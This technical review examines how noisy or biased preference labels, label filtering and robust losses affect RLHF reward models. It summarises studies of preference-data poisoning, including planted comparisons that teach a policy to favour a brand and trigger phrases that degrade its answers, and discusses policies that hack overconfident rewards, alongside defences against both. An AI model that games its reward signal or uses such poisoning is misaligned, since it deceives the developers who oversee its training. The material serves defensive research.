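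At that margin, a label that favours the phrase has a loss of 0.11, and a label against it has a loss of 2.30. A filter that drops the 80 labels with the highest loss, out of these 1,000, therefore takes all 80 from the 100 that go against the phrase. That leaves 900 labels for the phrase and 20 against it, which raises the phrase's log-odds to 3.8.

The table shows the log-odds under several treatments and how often a policy uses the phrase after optimization with a KL penalty, assuming β = 1 and a starting policy that uses the phrase in 1% of its responses.

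| Treatment | Log-odds of the phrase | Final share of responses with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 8% |
| Label smoothing, rate 0.1 | 1.52 | 4% |
| Robust DPO loss, rate 0.05 | 2.83 | 15% |
| Robust DPO loss, rate 0.1 | unlimited | 100% |
| Drop 80 counterexamples | 3.81 | 31% |
| Reverse 80 counterexamples | 3.89 | 33% |

With an assumed flip rate of 0.1, which Chowdhury and colleagues found best on Anthropic's comparisons, the robust loss treats all 100 counterexamples as random flips. Label smoothing reduces the phrase's effect on the reward, but only because it shrinks every reward margin.

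The filter also makes best-of-n worse, because it enlarges the phrase's effect relative to real quality. If the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, a response with the phrase outranks one without it 94% of the time before filtering and 99.6% after.

Overall accuracy can still improve. Only 1% of comparisons contain the phrase, so a gain of 0.1 percentage points on the other 99% would offset a loss of almost ten points on that 1%. If the held-out labels share the bias, the test may show no loss, since a reward model that always follows the phrase matches 90% of the labels on comparisons that contain it. Training several reward models doesn't help much, because they all learn to follow the phrase from the same data and so agree about it.

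### Errors that depend on the example

Some newer methods drop the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the earlier loss that includes flips in the likelihood, but gives each comparison its own flip probability ε. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates ε with a logistic regression on the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and the reward scores implied by the policy. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. If ε exceeds one half, training pushes the margin away from the recorded label. With ε = 0.9 and a margin of zero, the gradient with respect to the margin has size 0.4 and pushes away from the label, whereas the plain loss would push towards it with size 0.5.

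The method assumes that people choose according to their real preference and that something then reverses the choice. Each feature in the regression is an average or an absolute difference, so it stays the same if the two responses swap places. The regression can therefore learn that labellers make more mistakes on long responses, but not that they favour the longer response in a pair.

Suppose two responses are equally good and labellers choose the longer one 90% of the time. The true preference probability is 0.5, for which the method predicts an even split of labels whatever the value of ε, so no ε lets it fit the 90% and still recover the correct 50%. With ε = 0.05 it estimates that 94% of people prefer the longer response, and with ε = 0.95 it estimates 6%.

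Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on simulated errors. The table shows results with 40% of the training labels reversed, giving accuracy on clean held-out pairs and then the win rate against the starting policy. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's comparisons with a larger gap between preferred and rejected responses.

| Policy and data | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 / 64.4 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
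| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6 / 26.9 | 56.8 / 54.1 | 98.8 / 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 78.9 / 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1 / 35.4 | 63.1 / 36.7 | 78.5 / 59.0 |

These gains are large, but the simulation suited the method. It computed flip probabilities with a logistic function of the same features and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. The errors therefore filled one region of the feature space, and FA-DPO had to find that region's boundary, though Xu and colleagues made this harder by letting it use only the length features. On the original UltraFeedback labels, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but left its win rate at about 67%.

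The theory has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the method finds the right preferences if it has the right flip probabilities, and vice versa, but a model that has already learned to favour length has neither.

SelectiveRM has a related weakness. It leaves out labels that conflict with similar examples, on the assumption that correct labels are more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that errors imitating a systematic pattern in clean data may break this assumption.

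### From planted comparisons to the policy

A deliberate attack can produce very consistent errors. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to Anthropic's helpfulness data and to SHP, a set of Reddit answers ranked by votes. The added comparisons taught the reward model to prefer responses that mentioned a chosen company, organization or group favourably or unfavourably. They made up 4.6% of the Anthropic data and 1% of SHP.

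The planted comparisons hardly changed accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs, which was 71.8% on the Anthropic data with and without them. But they made the reward model much more likely to prefer a planted response over the one people had originally preferred. The rate rose from 22% to 88% on the Anthropic data and from 65% to 90% on SHP.

Training on best-of-n winners can quickly teach a policy such a preference. If a policy mentions the target in 5% of its responses and the reward model always ranks those first, the best of 32 responses mentions it 81% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter policy on best-of-32 winners for three rounds, testing 24 combinations of dataset, target and attitude. In 18 of them, mentions kept increasing and by the end appeared in responses to at least 10% of test prompts. In ten of the 12 combinations with a favourable attitude,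 the policy mentioned the target in response to at least 95% of prompts, even irrelevant ones. Unfavourable mentions were harder to teach, and five of the unfavourable combinations ended at 3% or less.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also put planted responses into the data that trained the starting policy, so the reward model was only partly responsible. To separate the two effects, they used a clean reward model to rank the affected policy's responses. It picked few responses with planted mentions early on, and picked them often only after most of the responses contained them. They therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the starting policy's data. They didn't run PPO, but they expect it to be vulnerable too.

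They also consider the planted data hard to detect because it closely resembles the original responses. Their figures suggest another reason. In the largest group of planted comparisons, the planted response was paired with one that people had already rejected. The clean SHP reward model agreed with 79.9% of the planted labels in this group, compared with 72.6% of ordinary labels, so a filter based on that model would probably drop a smaller share of this group than of the honest data. On the Anthropic data, the clean model agreed with only 57.7% of the group's labels, so a filter would have a better chance of catching them. In many of these comparisons, the planted response may really have been better, so the label could be correct even though the comparison teaches the reward model the wrong preference.

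### Robust losses and filters under attack

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether robust DPO protects a policy from planted comparisons. They trained Llama-2-7B to give less helpful or more harmful answers when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, and measured the average drop in the answers' ArmoRM score. The drop was 30.0 points with plain DPO, 28.6 with robust DPO and 22.7 with IPO, which had the smallest drop. Fu and colleagues attribute IPO's result partly to less overfitting. IPO also sets a fixed target for every margin, so a perfectly consistent cue can't produce unlimited margins. However, when the trigger was absent, IPO changed the model's answers more than any other method did.

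In another test, Fu and colleagues varied the planted share of the data and counted how often the policy mentioned a particular brand. For Llama-3-8B, each additional percentage point multiplied the mentions by about four. They conclude that even a little planted data can change a model's behaviour substantially. The same relationship also implies that cutting the planted share from 3% to 1.5% would reduce mentions about ninefold. A filter can therefore be useful without finding every planted comparison, as long as it flags them at a higher rate than the counterexamples that oppose them.

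Recent experiments suggest that planted comparisons are difficult to detect. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured responses with a negative attitude towards AI. After DPO, two models preferred the planted response in nearly all of these pairs, while their scores on the ordinary benchmark still improved. The attitude also appeared more often on new prompts, though it transferred only partially. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested filters that look for unusual internal representations of images, but they separated planted examples from clean ones poorly.

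*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a filter that drops the comparisons whose reversal would do the most damage, or gives them less weight, without needing to judge whether a label is wrong. At margin m, the recorded label pulls the margin up by σ(−m), and the reversed label would pull it down by σ(m). The difference is always 1, so the damage from a reversal depends on how much the two responses differ in the features that the policy uses, not on what the model has learned so far. The filter leaves an attacker less to gain from reversing labels, but the reward signal also loses correct labels on the pairs that differ most.

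Theoretical work is somewhat more reassuring. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) shows that an attacker may need to add a large set of comparisons to mislead RLHF. The 2025 analysis assumes simple linear forms for the reward and the policy, and leaves robust training methods to future work. It probably doesn't contradict the results on brand mentions, since adding one habit to a policy is easier than controlling its behaviour in general.

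### Adding comparisons instead of removing them

A developer can also weaken a misleading cue by adding comparisons in which it doesn't predict the label. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with responses written for other prompts. If a response written for the prompt is paired with one written for a different prompt, the first is labeled better. If both were written for other prompts, the pair is labeled a tie.

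In the phrase example, suppose the augmentation adds 2,000 ties in which only one response contains the phrase. Each tie counts as half a vote for either side, so the tally changes from 900–100 to 1,900–1,100, and the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.55. They don't reach zero because the original labels are still in the data. The paper's claim that the augmentation removes the influence of such cues is therefore too strong.

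Liu and colleagues also do the opposite of small-loss filtering. They keep only the new comparisons on which the existing reward model's predicted probability is off by at least 0.2. A model that gives the phrase log-odds of 2.2 predicts 90% on a tie, so this step keeps exactly the examples that contradict the model's preference for the phrase.

The test used 700,000 comparisons from eight public sources, and the preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of them. The augmentation raised the average accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The next table compares policies on AlpacaEval 2, first with the plain reward model and then with the augmented one. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long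 answers.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 36.9 / 47.7 | 50.1 / 53.2 | 3,072 / 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | 40.5 / 62.8 | 57.6 / 63.0 | 2,992 / 1,770 |
| DPO on reward-model labels | 33.5 / 52.5 | 41.1 / 43.3 | 2,416 / 1,723 |

The augmented model's policies won more often even without the length correction, but only by two to five points. Much of the larger gain seems to come from removing the length bias alone. ODIN, a method that separates length from quality but doesn't address other cues, reached 48.3% with DPO.

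Liu and colleagues also planted a stock opening phrase in 10% of the preferred responses and none of the rejected ones. No label contradicted this cue, so a filter had nothing to detect. They then randomly added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of a policy's responses. Best-of-n with the plain reward model favoured responses with the phrase, but the augmented reward model was much less affected.

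The method is less promising for cues that depend on the prompt. A response that flatters a user by agreeing with their opinion fits its own prompt, so it wins against any response written for a different prompt, just as an honest answer would. The new comparisons therefore provide little evidence against flattery.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found RRM's augmentation effective, and went further by training reward models on responses that exploit their weaknesses. The resulting reward models were harder to hack and produced better policies.

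*HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model without retraining it. A reward model computes its score as the dot product of a fixed vector and its internal representation of the response. From a small set of paired good and hacked responses, the method finds the directions in which the two responses' representations differ, then removes the part of the scoring vector that lies along them. A phrase that moves the representation only in those directions no longer affects the score. The paper tested eight reward models on 1,203 such pairs covering 13 kinds of hacking and found severe failures on some kinds. The edit made the models more robust and preserved their general ability. Like adversarial training, the method requires examples of the hacking it is meant to correct.

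### When cleaning can still help

Cleaning works against a consistent error if the wrong labels are a minority of the comparisons that contain the relevant feature. If 100 labels reward flattery and 900 penalize it, a filter that drops 80 high-loss labels removes them from the 100 that reward it. Planted comparisons can survive cleaning because they can make up 1% of a dataset and still be nearly all the comparisons that mention a particular company.

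When the error is in the majority, the developer needs trusted labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a small trusted set to estimate whether each training comparison helps or harms the reward model. The influence of comparison i is

−gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where g is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on comparison i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the comparison more weight would increase the loss on the trusted set. If the phrase splits evenly in the trusted set, the 900 labels in its favour get positive values and the 100 counterexamples get negative ones. A small-loss filter would rank them the other way round.

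Min and colleagues took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour long responses in one experiment, and 4.2% to favour flattery in another. They measured how often each detection method ranked a randomly chosen biased label as more suspicious than an unbiased one, where chance is 50%. Influence functions reached 80% for length and 71% for flattery. Methods based on the reward model's confidence, or on distance from the trusted examples, reached about 60%. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The figure fell to 62% when the trusted set came from another dataset.

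The method also found errors in the original labels. When people checked the 100 comparisons it ranked as most harmful, they judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. Among 100 random comparisons, 13 were mislabelled. Dropping everything the method flags would therefore discard many correct labels. Reversing the flagged labels improved the reward model's accuracy on the trusted sets, but Min and colleagues didn't train a policy with that model.

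Their trusted sets were also built for a known bias, with examples in which the better response was short or free of flattery. A random set of 50 comparisons would have only a 39% chance of including the phrase from the earlier example. *SAFER* (2025) may help developers who don't know which bias to look for. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. It then identifies the comparisons with the most influence on a given feature. A developer could notice that the reward model responds to a stock phrase and collect trusted labels for the comparisons that contain it.

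## Whether overconfident rewards are easier to exploit

In the planted-phrase example, filtering made the reward model surer of a preference that careful labellers didn't hold, and the policy then used the phrase more often. The general claim that noise-robust training makes rewards easier to exploit rests on four premises:

1. Robust training enlarges reward margins beyond what people's preferences justify.
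2. The enlargement carries over to responses unlike those in the training data.
3. The optimizer responds to the size of a reward as well as its rank.
4. The enlarged scores go to responses that are worse than they look.

Whether reward margins grow too large depends on the method. Symmetric losses and heavy filtering can push them towards infinity, while label smoothing shrinks them. Robust DPO restores them to the right size if the developer knows how often labels were flipped, so some of the increase may only reverse the shrinkage that random flips caused.

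The argument that overconfident rewards are easier to exploit fails for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking of rewards and not their size. The argument is stronger for PPO, although the developer can offset margins that are uniformly too large by raising the penalty weight. Wang and colleagues, in their work on tempering and tilting, fit the weight on the reward to a small set of prompts with known gold rewards, which would correct uniform overconfidence automatically. A single weight can't correct margins that are too large only for some responses. The argument therefore depends mostly on how the reward model scores unfamiliar responses and on which responses get inflated scores.

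### Scores on unfamiliar responses

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, examined how margins grow inside a reward model. The network turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and the last layer multiplies it by a vector W:

r = W · h = ‖W‖ ‖h‖ cos ψ

Here ‖W‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them. The length of W stayed close to its starting value of 1 throughout training. The gradient for W has size

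σ(−m) ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

where m is the margin. Early in training the two hidden states are close together, and later σ(−m) is small, so W never moves far. The margin can then grow only if the network moves the hidden states themselves. With the plain loss, the average distance between the states of the chosen and rejected responses kept growing, and so did its spread. The same network processes every response, so changes that fit the training pairs also shift the scores of responses that nobody compared.

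Hong and colleagues propose a penalty, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which adds λ times the square of the batch's average score to the Bradley-Terry loss. To test it, they used ArmoRM as the gold reward model and trained on 51,200 comparisons between responses from 17 language models. They then tested the reward models on four kinds of pairs:

- training prompts, with new responses from the same 17 models
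- new prompts, with responses from the same 17 models
- training prompts, with responses from four other models
- new prompts, with responses from the four other models

Unfamiliar response styles made rankings clearly less accurate. For one plain reward model, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.705 on new prompts answered by familiar models and 0.587 when the models were new too. If there are no ties, the reward model ranked 85% and 79% of pairs correctly. The penalized reward models agreed best with ArmoRM in all four tests.

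Three other losses test the effect of margin size more directly. The first loss added terms that push chosen and rejected scores further apart, and was consistently less accurate than the plain loss. A hinge loss, which stops enlarging a margin once it reaches a set value, sometimes beat the plain loss on responses from unfamiliar models. But a loss that removed the size of the scores did worse than the plain loss everywhere. So inflating margins seems to hurt accuracy on new responses, although their size also carries useful information. The gold model supplied every label, and Hong and colleagues didn't test a noise-robust loss.

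The paper's explanation of why the penalty works is less convincing than the result. The printed formula doesn't penalize a batch with scores of 10, −10, 8 and −8, because their average is zero. The paper derives a gradient that pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size, but that is the gradient of a penalty on the average of the squared scores. The printed penalty pulls every score in a batch equally, so it doesn't directly reduce the margins.

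The paper attributes overoptimization mainly to variation in the lengths of hidden states, but the lengths it plots vary by only about 7% for a Qwen model and 2% for a Llama model. If a hidden state becomes 2% longer without changing direction, a score of 5 rises only to 5.1. Most differences in score must therefore come from the direction of the hidden states.

### Shorter answers after training

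Hong and colleagues also trained policies with RLOO. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward to measure a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain reward model, but kept improving with the penalized one. In a larger test, they used 8-billion-parameter reward models and measured the policy on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
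|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Penalized reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The paper reports that the policy's responses were 40% shorter than those of its starting point, and that its win rate was 7% higher than that of the policy trained on the plain reward model. The 7% is a relative gain, equal to 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts, which could easily be chance. The plain reward model was another team's published checkpoint, so the two reward models may differ in more than the penalty.

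The drop in length is too large to dismiss, and results on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, suggest a reason for it. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style. As λ rose from 0 to 0.01, accuracy on these pairs increased from 47.8% to 55.7%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9% and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The penalty may therefore have helped mainly by weakening a preference for long, heavily formatted answers.

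Rewording a response shouldn't change its reward much, so paraphrases offer another way to check how scores carry over. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This training also made the model more robust to quite different changes to the text, and roughly halved the loss of accuracy from such changes on a set of difficult chat questions. When they used the model for alignment, the resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with a standard reward model. This supports the idea that unjustified score differences on altered responses harm the policy, but this experiment didn't involve a noise-robust loss either.

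### When a higher score means a worse response

Overconfidence and exploitability are different properties. Best-of-n and the ideal KL-penalized policy both change a response's probability based only on its score. Responses to the same prompt that share a score s therefore become more or less likely by the same factor, so their average true reward, T(s), doesn't change. The optimized policy's true reward is the average of T(s) over the scores its responses receive.

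If T(s) equals s at every score, proxy and true reward rise together and overoptimization is impossible. If T(s) rises more slowly than s, the reward model is overconfident and its scores overstate gains in true reward, but further optimization still raises the true reward. True reward can fall only if T(s) decreases as s increases somewhere in the range.

Suppose 90% of a policy's responses have a true reward of 0, 9% have a true reward of 1, and the remaining 1% get the highest score. The next table gives the average true reward at β = 1, first when the three groups score 0, 1 and 2, and then when every score is doubled.

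| True reward of the top-scoring 1% | Before training | Scores 0, 1, 2 | Scores 0, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| −2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.20 |

Doubling the margins helps if the top group really is the best, even though its score of 4 is far too high. If the top group is bad, doubling them turns a slight gain into a loss.

The larger margins from robust training tend to favour better responses when label errors are random, but when labellers share a bias, they favour whatever that bias favours. A calibration check on ordinary held-out pairs will probably miss the problem, because few of those pairs contain responses with the very high scores that optimization leads to. PPO can also do worse than this simple model predicts, since updates to a neural network don't depend on scores alone and may favour the worse of two equally scored responses.

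### Bounded rewards

If very high scores are unreliable, a developer can limit how much the policy gains from them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, keep the reward model and change the reward that the optimizer receives. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with a reference response from the starting policy:

shaped reward = σ( r(response) − r(reference) )

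This reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the response to the reference. It is 0.88 when the response scores 2 points higher than the reference, 0.993 when it scores 5 points higher, and never more than 1.

In the earlier example of exponential weighting, a bad response with a starting probability of 0.001 and a score of 10 reached a share of 96% at β = 1. PAR's slope at a lead of zero is 1/4, so setting β to 0.25 keeps the policy's response to small score differences the same. The bad response's share is then 0.7%.

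This protection disappears if the penalty is very weak. Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005 in their main experiments, and at that value the same formula gives the bad response nearly all the probability even with PAR. In their runs, bounding the reward probably helped by changing the course of training rather than its endpoint.

Overconfident rewards could affect the policy through PPO's value network, also called the critic. The critic minimizes squared errors, so very large rewards can make its estimates unstable and the policy updates too aggressive. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the critic's target to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ discounts later rewards. At their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to be very informative. It is more useful to know that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

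They first tested the idea with Gemma2-2B, using a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. To clean the data, they had kept only comparisons in which the chosen response had the higher annotated score, but the policy trained on the raw reward still hacked it severely. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2 after one pass of PPO, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

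| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescale so that the running minimum is 0 and the running maximum is 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping bounds the reward but completely failed to prevent hacking, probably because the bound rises with the policy's average score, so the policy can keep gaining from higher scores. A fixed ceiling on the reward did reduce hacking, as did raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1. During a second pass of PPO, the win rate fell with min-max rescaling but stayed high with PAR.

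Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's implied preference probabilities for the policy's responses with the judge's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 over the reference. Above that, higher scores predicted quality much less well. This is the most direct evidence that the scores a policy reaches under optimization are overconfident, although the reward model was trained with the ordinary loss and the judge was another language model.

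PAR's benefits were smaller in other settings. It did little to improve the best checkpoint's win rate and mainly kept the win rate high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. In some of the unshaped runs, including the one with Gemma2-9B, the proxy reward eventually collapsed along with the win rate. That part of the failure is unstable training rather than reward hacking, because a policy exploiting its reward model should keep getting a high proxy reward.

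PAR's results were mixed under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama-3.1-8B, the unshaped policy's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while the PAR policy's fell only to about 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, the unshaped reward did slightly better than PAR, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. Fu and colleagues see this as a sign that PAR helps largely by stabilizing the critic.

GRPO's normalization may also undo much of the effect of bounding rewards. If three responses score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference, PAR compresses their rewards to 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, but dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again, giving advantages of −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00. Without PAR, the advantages would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

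### Two meanings of calibration

Some work on reward hacking uses "calibration" in a sense unrelated to preference frequencies. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's calibrated reward as the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting as half. A response that outscores 95% of them gets 0.95, regardless of the margin.

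Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often. Under probability calibration, the first response's reward should be 0.41 higher than the second's if 60% of people prefer it, and 4.60 higher if 99% do. InfAlign's calibrated rewards are 0.75 and 0.25 in both cases. Even a reward model that ranked every response backwards would meet InfAlign's standard for calibration once its scores were converted to ranks, because the ranks would still spread evenly from 0 to 1. Balashankar and colleagues report that reward models are typically miscalibrated, but they mean that scores don't rise evenly with rank, which isn't evidence of overconfidence.

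Their transform removes the effect of inflated margins because it keeps only the ranks. It also limits how much the policy can favor any one response. If the policy maximizes the rank minus a KL penalty, no response becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as before (unless β is large, in which case the policy hardly changes). At β = 0.1, the one-in-1,000 bad response ends up with a share of about 1%, the same as under best-of-10, however high its original score was.

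Balashankar and colleagues estimated each rank from 100 sampled responses and trained policies with PPO at several penalty weights. At equal KL divergence, their policies had higher win rates than those from competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summarization. Win rate favours this method because, like the method, it ignores the size of an improvement. But on helpfulness, the judge model's average raw score was also higher, so discarding the margins didn't seem to hurt performance there.

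### A planted phrase and an unchanged ranking

In a test by Balashankar and colleagues, calibration also seems to make the reward model itself harder to exploit. They added a fixed phrase to the start of the preferred responses in the training data ("Sure" for helpfulness and a refusal for harmlessness), then put it on the worse responses in the test data. The calibrated reward models ranked more of the test pairs correctly than the uncalibrated ones.

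That result is puzzling because the paper proves that calibration preserves the order of responses to the same prompt. If the original reward model scores the response with the phrase higher, its calibrated version can't score the other one higher. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order, so calibrating the same scores exactly should leave it unchanged.

Ties could change accuracy slightly. With 100 samples, two responses get the same estimated rank if no sampled score falls between theirs. For two responses from the starting policy, this happens with probability 2/102, or about 2%. If a tie counts as half correct, ties can then change accuracy by at most one percentage point. Ties would be more common if the test responses often scored above or below all 100 samples, and they would raise accuracy most when the original model was wrong on most pairs.

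The calibrated models may also have been separate networks. The paper describes training uncalibrated and calibrated reward models, although its algorithm only transforms the scores of an existing one. A network trained to predict ranks could learn a different ordering and rely less on the phrase. In that case, the training would explain the improvement, and the test wouldn't show that an order-preserving transform protects against planted cues.

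### The cost of ignoring large differences

Limiting rewards also discards information. If two good responses score 3 and 6 above the reference, PAR gives them rewards of 0.953 and 0.998. Training on the unshaped reward at β = 1 multiplies the policy's relative preference for the better response by 20, while training with PAR at β = 0.25 multiplies it by only 1.2. If the lead of 6 reflects a real improvement, the policy learns little of it.

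Optimizing ranks also gains less true reward when people's preferences are stronger on some prompts than on others. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on one prompt and 99 to 1 on another, and each prompt has two equally common responses. Optimizing the ranks at β = 0.5 changes the policy equally on both prompts and raises the average true reward by 0.58. Optimizing the correct margins would change the policy mostly on the second prompt and raise the average true reward by 0.74 at the same total KL divergence. A filter that makes the two margins equal would lose reward in the same way as ranks, even though it ranks all the responses correctly.

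However, the benefit of better ranking can outweigh the harm from larger margins. In the Gaussian example, the less noisy reward model gave a larger gain in gold reward at equal KL divergence. It would keep that advantage even if cleaning also doubled every score, because the developer could double β to compensate. There are hints of this in the published results. SelectiveRM led to slightly safer policies despite its overconfidence, and the adaptive margin led to better summaries despite an unstable PPO run.

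### Penalizing uncertain scores

If unreliable high scores cause the damage, lowering only those scores should reduce hacking without flattening the rest. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, do this with a reward model that has several output heads. Each head gives a mean and a standard deviation for the reward. The mean from the most confident head serves as the nominal reward, and training maximizes

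λ × (nominal objective) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case objective)

where the worst case uses the least favourable of the plausible reward functions. AdvPO, another method from 2024, also builds reward uncertainty into a worst-case objective, as Fu and colleagues describe it.

Yan and colleagues argue that scoring a response too low does less harm in the long run than scoring it too high, because training makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer. They report better benchmark results than standard RLHF and more stable long runs. But they warn that relying on the worst case alone makes the policy too conservative. The worst-case term narrows the range of rewards and brings training closer to a constant reward, from which a policy learns nothing.

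The mixture doesn't always reverse a bad ranking. Suppose the most confident head gives a bad response a 9 and another head gives it a 1, while all heads give a good response a 2. The paper's small demonstration uses λ = 0.4. If the minimum applies to each response separately, that value gives the bad response 4.2 and still ranks it first. The good response ranks first only if λ is below 0.125.

The method also relies on the heads overrating different responses. Yan and colleagues assign each training example to a random head, but the heads share a base network and their examples come from the same dataset. A planted phrase that raises one head's score would therefore probably raise the others' too, leaving the worst-case reward almost as inflated as the nominal one.
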